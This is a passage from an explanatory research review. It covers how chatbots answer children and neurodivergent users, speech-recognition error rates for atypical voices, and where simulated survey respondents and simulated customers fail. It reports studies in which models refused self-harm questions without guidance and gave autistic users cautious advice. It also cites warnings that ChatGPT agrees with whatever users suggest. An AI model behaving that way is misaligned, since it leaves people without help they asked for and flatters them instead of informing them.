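A language model simulating a person with dyslexia can easily produce misspelled words, but it receives text as pieces of words, so it never has to connect letters with sounds as a beginning reader does. Researchers would need to check whether it makes errors on the same words as dyslexic readers. A simulated person with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, might need to fail to name a fork while still knowing what a fork is for.

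Psych-201 already provides some of the necessary data because it records diagnoses for some of its participants. Researchers could also repeat the Telephone experiment with language models, having them retell the same story in autistic, non-autistic and mixed chains. They would first need to limit the models' memory so that the models forget details about as fast as people do. Crompton and colleagues' human participants lost similar amounts of information in all three kinds of chain. If a model's chains lost far more whenever the prompt described someone as autistic, the model would be simulating a difficulty that these 311 people did not show.

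## How well do AI systems serve children and neurodivergent people who use them?

By default, chatbots answer children's questions as if an adult had asked them, but they adapt well when the prompt states the child's age. They also change their advice when a user mentions being autistic, and autistic people disagree about whether the changes help. Speech recognition makes the most errors on voices that differ most from a typical adult's, and training on more such voices narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Most of the evidence of failure comes from tests with written questions or recordings. Autistic people who describe their own use report large benefits and some harms, such as becoming dependent on a chatbot to write for them.

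### Answering a child's question

*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested 13 language models on questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. The researchers read online discussions in which parents, teachers and childcare workers described children's questions, then wrote 500 of their own, 50 in each of ten categories such as bullying, physical health, online privacy and harmless curiosity.

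The models answered each question under three conditions. In the first, the question gave no sign of the writer's age, as in "How are babies made?" In the second, it included hints that the writer was a child, such as adding that a girl at school knows the answer but won't tell. In the third, the question had no hints, but a separate instruction told the model it was responding to a child aged 7 to 11. A DeepSeek language model then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The table gives averages across the 13 models.

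| Quality of the answer | No sign of age | Hints of a child | Stated age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids harmful or misleading content | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Suits a child's understanding | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Has a supportive tone | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Encourages good choices | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Sets limits and suggests a safe adult | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

The judge also labeled what was wrong with each answer, and the researchers sorted the labels into six groups. Of the 6,500 answers given with no sign of the child's age (500 questions for each of 13 models), 88.0 percent were labeled a developmental mismatch, meaning they did not suit a child of this age. The judge labeled 79.6 percent as insufficient safeguarding, such as failing to direct the child to a trusted adult, 32.5 percent as lacking emotional support, and 25.1 percent as refusing without giving guidance.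 An answer could fall into several groups, and the percentages for all six add up to 242, an average of about 2.4 groups per answer.

The percentages are shares of answers faulted by one language model acting as a judge. It applied a demanding standard, holding each answer to a child's needs even though nothing in the prompt suggested a child. An adult who asks what happens if someone takes too much pain medicine needs a fuller answer than a nine-year-old does. The 88 percent figure therefore mostly measures how far the models' default answers, which suit adults, differ from answers for a child. Those defaults still affect children, because many of the questions that Arif and colleagues found in online discussions contained no obvious clue to the speaker's age.

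Some of the failures would be serious for users of any age. In the self-harm category, 83.8 percent of answers were refusals without adequate guidance. Arif and colleagues also examined 65 answers to questions in which a parent or relative might be hurting the child. Sixteen recommended talking to a parent or family member without qualification, and only 20 explicitly suggested talking to an adult who was not involved.

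Hints about the child's age reduced most kinds of failure, but the share of answers with factual errors rose from 3.4 to 7.6 percent. Simpler explanations may leave out qualifications that made the original answer correct. Some of the hints also contained false claims, such as one from a video that a cup of cough syrup cures a cold, which gave the models more chances to make mistakes.

The language of the question strongly affected the scores of weak models. When the researchers translated the questions without hints into Urdu, the average score of Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest model, fell from 2.79 to 1.27, close to the lowest possible. The larger Gemma 4-31B scored higher in Urdu (3.34) than in English (2.82).

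In another test, a language model played a child and asked five questions in a row. The weaker models' answers got worse as the conversation continued, mainly because the models refused more often and became less supportive. Stating the child's age raised the scores but did not significantly slow the decline. Human annotators judged 70 percent of the simulated child's questions clearly childlike and 4 percent not childlike at all, so the test only approximates a conversation with a real child.

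The scores are also uncertain. The DeepSeek judge was stricter on average than six other language models that were tried, and its scores were not calibrated against human experts' scores. The researchers mostly tested small or inexpensive models, such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the companies' strongest models may do better.

### Why does stating the age help?

When given an age, the best model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 4.98 out of 5. Yet when other researchers told GPT-5.4 to take a children's intelligence test as a 7-year-old, it did slightly better than when it played a 16-year-old. This is probably because explaining something to a child takes different skills from thinking like one. A teacher can explain evaporation to seven-year-olds by using short words, a gentle tone and the example of a drying puddle, but to imitate one of them she would have to set aside what she knows and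 make that pupil's mistakes.

The training data probably adds to the difference between how well models talk to children and how well they imitate them. Adults have written many storybooks, lesson plans and parenting guides, which contain examples of how to talk to a child. A corpus may therefore have many of these examples even if it has little writing by children for a model to imitate.

The two tests also used different evidence. The intelligence test had questions with right answers and norms from real children, while in the other, a DeepSeek judge assessed whether an answer looked suitable. No child read those answers, so even a score of 4.98 does not show that a seven-year-old would understand them. Researchers could find out by asking children to explain an answer in their own words.

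Arif and colleagues also trained a model, KIDLlama, on answers to which the judge had given full marks. It scored 4.92 when nothing indicated the user's age and 4.95 when the age was stated, so it seems to answer everybody as if they were a child. This is reasonable for a product that only children use, but it would annoy adults using a general chatbot, and the benchmark has no adult users to measure that effect. A general chatbot needs some way to tell who is asking, and a company that learns a user is under 13 has to follow the legal limits on collecting children's data.

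### Telling a model that the user is neurodivergent

Gupta and Buryi (2026) made a similar comparison with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*. Newer models have since replaced both models. They wrote 24 questions and four profiles of imaginary users: one with ADHD, one autistic, one dyslexic, and one with both ADHD and autism. Each profile listed the person's traits and preferred style of answer.

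The models answered with no profile, with a profile alone, and with a profile plus instructions to organize answers with headings and lists, break tasks into small steps, never advise users to hide their traits, and acknowledge the user's experience before giving advice. The experiment produced 576 responses.

Many of the changes were in layout and tone. With the full instructions, responses were 22 percent longer on average, had about two more headings and used about 13 more words for each numbered step. The profile alone produced a large part of this effect. It also cut the models' use of words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" by more than three quarters. Gupta and Buryi argue that headings and longer steps show a deeper change than tone does. But they did not check whether the longer steps were more useful, and the instructions had asked for headings and steps.

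The clearest change in substance was in advice about masking, which means hiding one's neurodivergent traits to seem typical. Masking can be exhausting and bad for mental health. In one question, a user whose boss kept telling them to "read the room" in meetings asked how to act more normal. Two language models scored each response from 0 to 4 for how strongly it encouraged masking.

| Average masking score (0 to 4) | No profile | Profile alone | Profile and instructions |
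|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

Gupta and Buryi report that the average score fell with full instructions by 44 percent for Claude and 36 percent for GPT-5. Because these are changes in an average, the number of responses that recommended masking may have fallen by more or less. The exact size of the drops is also uncertain because elsewhere they give the final scores as 0.29 and 0.40, which would make both drops nearly half.

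The profile alone hardly changed the scores, so the improvement came from the instructions, one of which forbade advising users to mask. The result shows that the models can follow such a rule, but developers who want this have to state the rule. Responses also acknowledged users' experiences better with the full instructions, which included a request to do so.

No neurodivergent person rated the responses, so it is unclear whether users would prefer them. When given the instructions, both models told the user with the demanding boss that acting normal was the wrong goal and offered ways to work out what the boss meant. Some users would find this a relief, but others who fear losing their jobs might want the practical tips they asked for. The two judging models also disagreed about which responses were condescending or relied on stereotypes, so the study provides no reliable evidence on those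 harms.

### Advice to stay at home

Although the profiles barely changed advice about masking, mentioning autism can change other advice considerably. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, turned 12 stereotypes about autistic people into everyday dilemmas. In one that tests the stereotype of introversion, a tired user asks whether to join coworkers for drinks or politely decline. Six models from 2024 and 2025 produced 345,000 recommendations. Some prompts described the user as autistic, others gave the user a stereotypical trait or its opposite, and the rest did not describe the user.

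Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining social invitations 74.4 percent of the time when the prompt said the user was autistic, compared with 15.5 percent when it did not mention autism. Across the six models, mentioning autism made this advice about 2.4 times as likely on average. Most models also became more likely to recommend avoiding confrontations, dates and unfamiliar activities. Their advice hardly changed in dilemmas about honesty.

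Stereotypes explain only part of this shift. If the models treated "autistic" as another word for "introverted", the two words would change the advice most in the same dilemmas, so their effects would be strongly correlated. Wohn and colleagues calculated this correlation for every stereotype, and each model's average was between 0.01 and 0.33. A general preference for caution toward autistic users would fit the results better.

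Such caution is an error only if it gives autistic users worse advice than they would otherwise receive, and autistic users do not all want the same thing. The researchers showed examples to 11 autistic adults. One was furious that a model had discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out, while another thought the advice made some sense. A third appreciated the caution because pushing herself could lead to burnout. Some found the answers to autistic users more specific and easier to act on. Most said they would mention their autism when asking a chatbot for advice about other people, and one said they would not.

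The interviews also suggest that a model's explanation can make its advice more acceptable without improving it. Many participants assumed from the bar charts that the models were biased or condescending, but judged them less harshly after reading the models' explanations. One participant expected condescension but found an explanation about the autistic person's comfort. That explanation may have corrected an unfair first impression or made a stereotype sound considerate.

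### What autistic users report

Several studies have found that autistic people value chatbots. Park and colleagues review work in which users praised the clear and courteous answers and said chatbots gave them a sense of agency. The review also covers communication devices for people who have difficulty speaking, which took autistic users much less physical and mental effort when a language model helped compose the messages. Another system helped autistic children who speak very little talk with their parents. It reduced some of the pressure on the parents, and the children enjoyed the conversations more.

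Praise and complaints often appear in the same study. Wohn and colleagues describe an experiment by Jang and colleagues in which autistic participants preferred a chatbot's advice on workplace communication to a person's. They liked its structured answers, earnest tone and convenience, but some said it made wrong assumptions about them. Professionals warned that its advice could be misleading and often took a neurotypical point of view. A high satisfaction rating is therefore weak evidence that the advice was good.

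For *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,984 posts about ChatGPT and autism from Reddit, X and Tumblr, and analyzed those in which autistic people described their own experience. Some pasted in jumbled thoughts and got back a plan that helped them start a task. One wrote "at public pool, overwhelmed. I'm autistic. Help" and said the reply helped. Others asked ChatGPT to soften blunt messages to colleagues or to explain what someone else's message really meant. Both kinds of help are useful because autistic and non-autistic people can misread each other.

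The same uses could become harmful. One person began by using ChatGPT to improve emails and eventually could not send one without it. They felt that algorithms were now talking to people through them, and called this "the ultimate masking". A rule against advising users to mask would not have protected this person, because ChatGPT wrote the masked emails itself.

People also disagreed about whether ChatGPT should help with diagnosis. One said that a questionnaire ChatGPT wrote had confirmed beyond doubt that they were autistic, while another warned that ChatGPT tends to agree with whatever users suggest. Ma and colleagues list reinforcing delusions as one of the risks, but the people they quote on this point are mostly warning others or criticizing ChatGPT for being too agreeable. Their evidence of dependence is stronger because it includes a first-person account.

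Posts like these can show that a benefit or harm occurs, but not how often, since people with strong experiences are more likely to write about them. Unlike the tests above, though, they describe real use, including dependence and the loss of one's own voice. The cautious advice to autistic users came from invented dilemmas, and Wohn and colleagues did not follow real users to see whether they turned down more invitations. Researchers also wrote all the questions that led to unsuitable answers for children, so those answers show only what a child could receive.

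### Speech recognition for unusual voices

Speech recognition provides the clearest measurements of how well a system trained mainly on typical adults serves other people, because researchers can compare its output with what the speaker said. The usual score is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words)/words spoken.

If a child says "can I have the red ball" and the system writes "can I have a bread ball now", the transcript has two wrong words and one extra word. The child spoke six words, so the error rate is 50 percent. The rate can exceed 100 percent if the system adds enough words.

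#### Dysarthria and stuttering

*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on the speech of people with dysarthria, or difficulty controlling the muscles that produce speech. Causes of dysarthria include cerebral palsy and Parkinson's disease. People with dysarthria are not necessarily neurodivergent, but recordings of their speech are also scarce.

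The leading services had error rates of about 1 to 2 percent for mild dysarthria, within the usual range of under 5 percent for typical speech. For severe dysarthria, every service's error rate was above 51 percent. The study had only eight speakers, two of them with mild dysarthria, so the figures could change with a larger sample. Language models that accept audio did no better on severe dysarthria than ordinary speech recognizers. GPT-4o sometimes transcribed such speech in the wrong language, and prompting it for a verbatim transcript cut its error rate from 60.1 to 52.9 percent.

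Speech recognition has improved for people with dysarthria, but less than for other speakers. According to *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (2025), the lowest error rates fell by a factor of three for dysarthric speech between 2008 and 2023, and by a factor of five for other speech. The ratio of the dysarthric error rate to the rate for other speech therefore grew by two thirds.

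A speech recognizer's error rate on stuttered speech depends on which transcript counts as correct. If someone says "my my my brother called", a dictation program should probably write "my brother called", but a speech therapist may need every repetition. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) compared 11 recognizers using both kinds of transcript. The recognizer with the lowest error rate for intended words, 13.9 percent, had a rate of 22.0 percent for the exact words. A different recognizer was best for the exact words, at 17.2 percent, but had a rate of 27.4 percent for intended words. By comparison, *On the Difficulty of Token-Level Modeling of Dysfluency and Fluency Shaping Artifacts* (2025) reports that recognizers get up to 95 percent of words right in fluent speech.

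These scores come from recordings, but the problem also affects products. Toyin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which voice assistants often failed to understand people who stutter, especially those with more severe stutters.

#### Children

*Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reviews tests of speech recognition on recordings from head-mounted cameras. In one set of recordings, the error rate was 12 percent for adults and 18 percent for children aged 3 to 5. In another, from American homes, it was 30 to 37 percent for adults and 21 to 111 percent for children, with higher rates at younger ages. Whisper, a widely used recognizer from OpenAI, tends to output words when nobody is talking, which can push an error rate above 100 percent.

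*Deep Learning Techniques for Phoneme Recognition in Italian Children's Speech* (2026) reports that a speech recognizer trained only on adults left out 17.7 percent of the sounds in children's speech. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) reports higher error rates for children with higher severity scores on a standard autism assessment. This pattern held both for children up to age 8 and for older children, so age alone does not explain the errors.

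Some children's speech is much easier to recognize. *Improving Child Speech Recognition and Reading Mistake Detection by Using Prompts* (2025) found that two versions of Whisper had error rates of only 9.3 and 9.4 percent when children read aloud. A developer could reasonably accept those error rates in a reading app, but they are weak evidence of how well a toy would understand a toddler in a noisy kitchen.

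#### What training on these voices achieved

Developers can fine-tune a speech recognizer by training it further on the speech it handles badly. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, did this with about 950 hours of recordings from more than 1,100 people with Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome, stroke or ALS, a disease that weakens the muscles. Their best system had a word error rate of 11.7 percent on people who were not in the training data, compared with 21.5 percent for the baseline system from the organizers of the competition they entered.

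They also grouped 124 new speakers by how accurately Whisper transcribed their speech. The table shows the share of characters, rather than words, that their own recognizer got wrong on sentences that were not in its training data.

| How hard Whisper found the speaker | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly difficult | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| Moderately difficult | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
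| Severely difficult | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| Very severely difficult | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

Fine-tuning removed the largest share of errors for the people who were hardest to understand, but the recognizer still got nearly a third of the characters in their transcripts wrong. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether a transcript with that many errors is usable.

Tests that reuse sentences from the training data can exaggerate such gains. For new speakers, the fine-tuned recognizer got 2.6 percent of characters wrong in sentences that other people had said in the training data and 6.4 percent wrong in new sentences. Part of the difference arose because the familiar sentences were often shorter. Even so, a company that tests its product only on the commands it trained on will probably overestimate how well customers can use it for conversation.

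Fine-tuning has helped other groups too. In *Adapting Whisper for Lightweight and Efficient Automatic Speech Recognition of Children* (2025), it cut word error rates on children's speech by 36 to 55 percent, with the largest improvement in the smallest version of Whisper. In *STEAMROLLER* (2026), the word error rate for stuttered speech fell by much less, from 21.5 to 18.3 percent.

Speech recognition can improve for a minority without getting worse for the majority. *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language* (2026) reports that training on artificially generated stuttering improved recognition of both stuttered and fluent speech. Stutters are detectable in the audio, so a recognizer can learn to handle stuttered and fluent speech differently instead of compromising between them.

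Developers of software that infers emotions from faces or voices often rely on people to label the expressions, because there is no record of the correct answers. Park and colleagues cite research showing that non-autistic people may struggle to recognize autistic people's facial expressions. If people with this difficulty labeled the training data, a model could learn their mistakes and still score well against their labels. Researchers could detect these mistakes by comparing the model's answers with autistic people's own reports of what they felt.

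## What goes wrong when simulated people stand in for real ones?

Simulated participants can predict the average results of many American survey experiments about as well as human forecasters. They are less reliable for particular groups. In recent tests, some models simulated older Europeans as lonelier than young adults, when the reverse was true, and one simulated older Koreans with little schooling as having computer skills that few of them have.

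### Why simulate people?

Recruiting a representative sample takes time and money, while a language model can fill in a thousand questionnaires in an afternoon. According to Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico*, researchers can use simulated participants to run cheap pilot studies, test assumptions and estimate how many people a real study will need. Companies also test AI agents with simulated customers, because a human tester may need half an hour or more to work through four requests.

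*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews proposals to simulate small minorities, elites, people from the past, and respondents to questionnaires too long for a human to finish. In these cases, researchers have the least human data for checking the simulated answers.

Simulating survey participants drew wide attention in 2023, when Argyle and colleagues gave a language model short backstories based on real participants' demographic details and had it answer as each of them. They reported that these "silicon samples" reproduced the answers of subgroups and the links between people's backgrounds, attitudes and behavior. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) describes later work that qualified this result. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found large differences between models' opinions and those of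 American demographic groups, and naming the group in the prompt reduced these differences only modestly. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that simulated answers could match survey averages but varied less than real ones. The links between people's characteristics and their answers also often differed from those in the real data, and some were reversed.

### Predicting the results of experiments

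The best evidence for simulated participants comes from 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer in the role of many different Americans under each experimental condition, then took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, measured in 105,165 people, the predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

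The version later published in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants and reaches much the same conclusion. GPT-4 had probably not just memorized the results, because the correlation remained high for studies not yet published or posted online when its training data ended. The researchers also tested predictions for 606 effects from 15 megastudies, very large experiments that compare many treatments at once. These correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

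However, GPT-4 consistently overestimated the size of the effects, an error that correlation does not measure. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. Those predictions would help a researcher choose the best message, but a researcher who used them to plan a study would recruit far too few participants, because detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many.

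An accurate average effect can also hide a minority who respond differently. If a message persuades most people but puts off a small group, a model that predicts the same gain for everybody will still look accurate on average.

Other experiments have been harder to simulate. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Cui and colleagues of 156 psychology and management experiments, which found a correlation of only about 0.5 between simulated and real effects. Depending on the model, simulated participants reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people. If one model had both rates, a significant simulated result would be no evidence that an effect was real. The share of main effects that the models reproduced fell from 77 to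 42 percent on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

Low variation in simulated answers may explain some of the false positives. If simulated answers have half the standard deviation of real ones, the same difference between group means produces twice the Cohen's *d*, so a smaller sample is enough to make that difference statistically significant.

### Groups as outsiders see them

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) argue that simulated participants misrepresent social groups in three ways. The models describe a group the way outsiders do, portray its members as too similar, and reduce a person to the one trait named in the prompt.

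To test the first claim, the researchers compared models' answers with those of two sets of people. Members of a group answered for themselves, and outsiders gave the answers they expected from members. As Hullman and colleagues explain, the questions asked for opinions and for accounts of what it is like to have a certain identity. The researchers converted the answers into numerical codes that are close together when texts have similar meanings. The models' answers tended to be closer to the outsiders' answers than to the members'.

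For example, a sighted person asked to answer as a blind person might write about living in darkness, while a blind person might complain about websites that don't work with a screen reader. A model that wrote about darkness would sound plausible to most readers but be wrong about what matters to blind people. The likely cause, as with children, is that much of the training data about blind people probably comes from sighted people.

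Comparing a simulated answer with answers from a group's members and from outsiders is more informative than asking readers whether it seems realistic, because readers who are outsiders may prefer the stereotype. But similarity of meaning is a coarse measure. It does not identify which statements are wrong, and a simulated answer can be closer to the outsiders' answers while still resembling the members' fairly well.

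#### Flattening within groups and exaggeration between them

Several studies have found that simulated answers vary less than human ones. But *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic subgroups. The simulated respondents also made some answers look nearly universal.

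These findings are compatible. Suppose 60 percent of young adults and 45 percent of older adults support a new tax. A model that attributes each group's more common view to nearly all its members might predict 95 and 10 percent. Each simulated group would then be far more uniform than the real one, and the gap between the groups would be 85 points instead of 15. A politician who saw these figures would think the generations were sharply divided over the tax, when their views mostly overlap.

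When models estimated everyday norms in 90 societies, by contrast, they underestimated the differences between societies. A researcher therefore can't correct simulated answers by shrinking or stretching every difference by the same amount.

#### One trait and what comes with it

People often hold views that are unusual for their group. Hullman and colleagues cite research in which models gave less consistent answers when a persona combined a political identity with an unexpected opinion, such as a conservative who favors open immigration. A simulated sample may therefore under-represent people who disagree with their group, whom pollsters and campaigners often want to find.

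Telling a model one fact about a person can also change other traits it simulates. Zhang and Ma (2026) point out in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* that a model told that a person is 65 may also simulate them as retired, in poorer health or on a different income. If a gym chain simulates customers aged 45 and 65 and finds that the older ones would pay less, it might conclude that age reduces interest in exercise, when the model had simulated the older customers as having less money.

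#### Does it help to provide more detail?

One response is to build a digital twin, a simulated participant based on extensive information about one real person. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which Park and colleagues interviewed 1,000 people in depth and used the interviews to simulate each person's answers to a large American survey. The twins matched people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later. If people repeated 80 percent of their answers, for example, the twins would have matched 68 percent.

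Zhang and Ma tested simulated twins, built from people's earlier survey answers, on 17 tasks. Average accuracy was between 68 and 72 percent, depending on the model, but a twin can score well by knowing what most people say. When they checked whether the twins could predict which people would give higher or lower answers to the same question, the correlations were mostly below 0.30. In about half the tasks, they were within the range that random answers would produce.

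The twins also lacked some common human biases. In one problem, roughly 45 percent of people typically refuse a vaccine that carries a risk of its own. The twins' refusal rates ranged from 0.2 to 9.4 percent across the five models with reported rates. A health agency that used such twins to plan a vaccination campaign could badly underestimate how many people it needed to persuade.

Estimates of differences between groups are particularly sensitive to small errors. If a model overestimates one party's charitable donations by a dollar and underestimates the other's by a dollar, its overall average may be exactly right while its estimate of the gap is off by two dollars. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which labels from a language model were 90 percent accurate. Statistical analysis using these labels was still biased by roughly 30 percent, and its 95 percent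 confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Developers often test AI customer service agents by having another language model play the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared these simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Everyone asked the same agent, built on GPT-4o, for help with retail orders in English. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. The agent succeeded if it made exactly the right changes to the shop's records and provided the information the customer needed.

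The researchers chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty. The agent had failed the hardest tasks in all five trial runs with a simulated customer and had succeeded at the easiest in all five. Each human participant did four tasks. The American participants described themselves as either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

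The agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with AAVE speakers. The gap was statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. With simulated customers, the agent had succeeded in 50 percent of the same tasks. A company that tested only on simulated customers would therefore have estimated the agent's average success accurately for speakers of Standard American English but overestimated it by more than 10 percentage points for AAVE speakers.

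#### Measuring how well the simulation fits

An average can be right because errors cancel out. Suppose the agent succeeds with simulated customers in 20 percent of hard tasks and 80 percent of easy ones, while the rates with real customers are 30 and 70 percent. Both averages are 50 percent if the two kinds of task are equally common, but the simulation is off by 10 points each time. Seshadri and colleagues therefore calculated a calibration error:

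calibration error = Σ *w*ᵢ |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|,

where *h*ᵢ is the success rate with humans at difficulty level *i*, *s*ᵢ is the rate with simulated customers, and *w*ᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. In the example, the error is 10 percentage points. A lower number means that simulated customers are a better guide to how the agent will do with real ones.

| Group | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
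|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Ages 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Ages 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| Ages 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Ages 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| Ages 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| Ages 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, ages 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, ages 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, ages 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

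The gap in success between the two American groups grew from 8 points among the youngest adults to 19 among the oldest. But the researchers recruited only 22 AAVE speakers aged 55 or over, compared with about 40 people in each of the other groups, so the size of the gap at that age is uncertain. Success rates did not differ significantly between countries.

Some of the calibration error comes from chance. About 40 people doing four tasks each provide only around 27 conversations at each difficulty level. With so few conversations, success rates would often be off by 7 or 8 points even if the simulation were perfect, and the formula counts errors in either direction. The differences between India, Kenya and Nigeria are therefore too small to interpret. The researchers also sorted the tasks using just five simulated runs. If the agent normally succeeds at a task 30 percent of the time, it has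 a 17 percent chance of failing five times in a row, which would put the task among those with a supposed success rate of zero. But this inflates the error for every group, so it doesn't explain why the error was so much larger for AAVE speakers than for speakers of Standard American English.

The study cannot separate dialect from race, since it recruited no Black speakers of Standard American English, but it does suggest how simulated customers differ from people in general. The simulated customers used expressions such as "please", "thank you" and "sorry" in 39 percent of their messages, compared with 20 percent for humans. They also seem to have followed their instructions more precisely. Among 45 failed conversations of each kind, the researchers blamed the customer alone for 62 percent of the failures with humans and 40 percent of those with simulated customers. An agent tested on simulated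 customers like these encounters few vague or incomplete requests.

Changing how the simulated customers behaved reduced the calibration error for some groups but raised it for others. Telling them to be less polite reduced the error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving them a typical local name and a home city reduced it by 7.9 points for Indians and raised it by 8.6 for Kenyans. The agent in all these tests was a model from May 2024. Current agents may well succeed more often with everyone, but that wouldn't show that the gap between groups has narrowed.

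### Are older people lonely?

In a 2022 survey of France, Italy, Poland and Sweden, adults aged 18 to 34 reported more loneliness than those aged 65 or over, although many people assume that loneliness is mainly a problem of old age. Respondents said how often they lacked companionship, felt left out and felt isolated, and their combined answers gave a score from 3 (least lonely) to 9. Young adults averaged between 5.1 and 5.4 in the four countries, and older adults between 4.0 and 4.3.

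Li and colleagues asked three models to play someone of a given age group in each country and answer the same questions. They also asked each model to estimate, without playing a role, what share of the age group would get each score. The table shows the older group's average minus the younger group's, so a negative number means young adults are lonelier.

| | France | Italy | Poland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
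| People in the survey | −1.00 | −0.89 | −1.10 | −1.30 |
| Mistral Small 4, simulated people | 0.93 | 1.23 | 1.37 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, simulated people | −0.23 | 0.65 | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, simulated people | −0.93 | −0.86 | −0.63 | −0.74 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, direct estimate | −0.95 | −0.85 | −0.59 | −0.69 |

Mistral clearly reversed the age gap in loneliness in three countries and Terra in two, mainly because they overstated older people's loneliness. In Poland, for example, Mistral's simulated older adults averaged 6.3, while the real ones averaged 4.3. Only DeepSeek got the direction of the gap right in every country, but it understated loneliness in both age groups. In France and Italy, those two errors almost canceled out, so its estimate of the gap was more accurate than its estimate for either group.

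A demographic label can make a model's predictions worse. Mistral predicted the two age groups' survey answers less accurately when the prompt stated an age than when it named only the country. This happened even though the model gave the same answer for both groups when no age was stated.

Terra's direct estimates were much better than its role-play, particularly in France and Italy. The model evidently had usable information about who is lonely, but its answers as an older person did not reflect it. The pattern fits a stereotype of lonely old age, though Li and colleagues caution that their experiment cannot establish the cause. Their profiles contained only a country, an age group and a date, so richer descriptions might produce better answers. Small changes in the wording of the introduction also reversed Terra's gap in France and Sweden.

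### Can older people use a computer?

The error was in the opposite direction for digital skills. *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, 2026) used a Korean survey in which 6,245 adults rated how well they could do seven things on a computer without help, such as installing a program or sending a file. Each answer ranged from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("very much"), so totals could range from 7 to 28. Song and Hong then had an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, answer as 1,300 imaginary Koreans whose mix of age, sex, education and region matched the population's.

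Real people aged 60 or over with no more than primary schooling averaged 7.48, barely above the minimum of 7. Their simulated counterparts averaged 14.63, or about 2 ("not really") on each question. Among the real people, 86.3 percent answered "not at all" to all seven questions, while none of the simulated people did.

The model avoided the lowest answer in every group, choosing it for 0.2 percent of the computer questions, compared with 21.5 percent for real people. Some profiles may have given it too little information. Of the 59 imaginary people in the oldest and least educated group, only one had a profile that mentioned low ability with technology. But even when a profile stated that the person had not used the internet in the past month, the model answered "not at all" to only 17 percent of the computer questions, compared with 78 percent for real people who had not used it. The prompt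 included an instruction to avoid stereotypes, but removing it made almost no difference.

A common quality check would have missed the error. Researchers often calculate Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who score well on one question also tend to score well on the others. It was 0.94 for the simulated answers and 0.97 for the human ones, both excellent. Song and Hong show that someone developing a questionnaire from the simulated data would probably have added only harder questions and merged the two lowest answer options, because almost no simulated respondents chose the lowest. The human data showed that the questionnaire needed easier questions too.

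The study covers one model and one Korean questionnaire, and people rated their own skills. Even so, a seven-point difference on a 21-point range is too large for modesty to explain, especially when so many people say they can do none of the tasks.

### An illustration: a subsidy application goes online

This invented case uses the figures above. A city plans to take applications for a heating subsidy through a website that works only on a computer. The city has 10,000 residents aged 60 or over with no more than primary schooling, and their skills match those in the Korean survey. These residents are hard to reach, so the planners simulate them.

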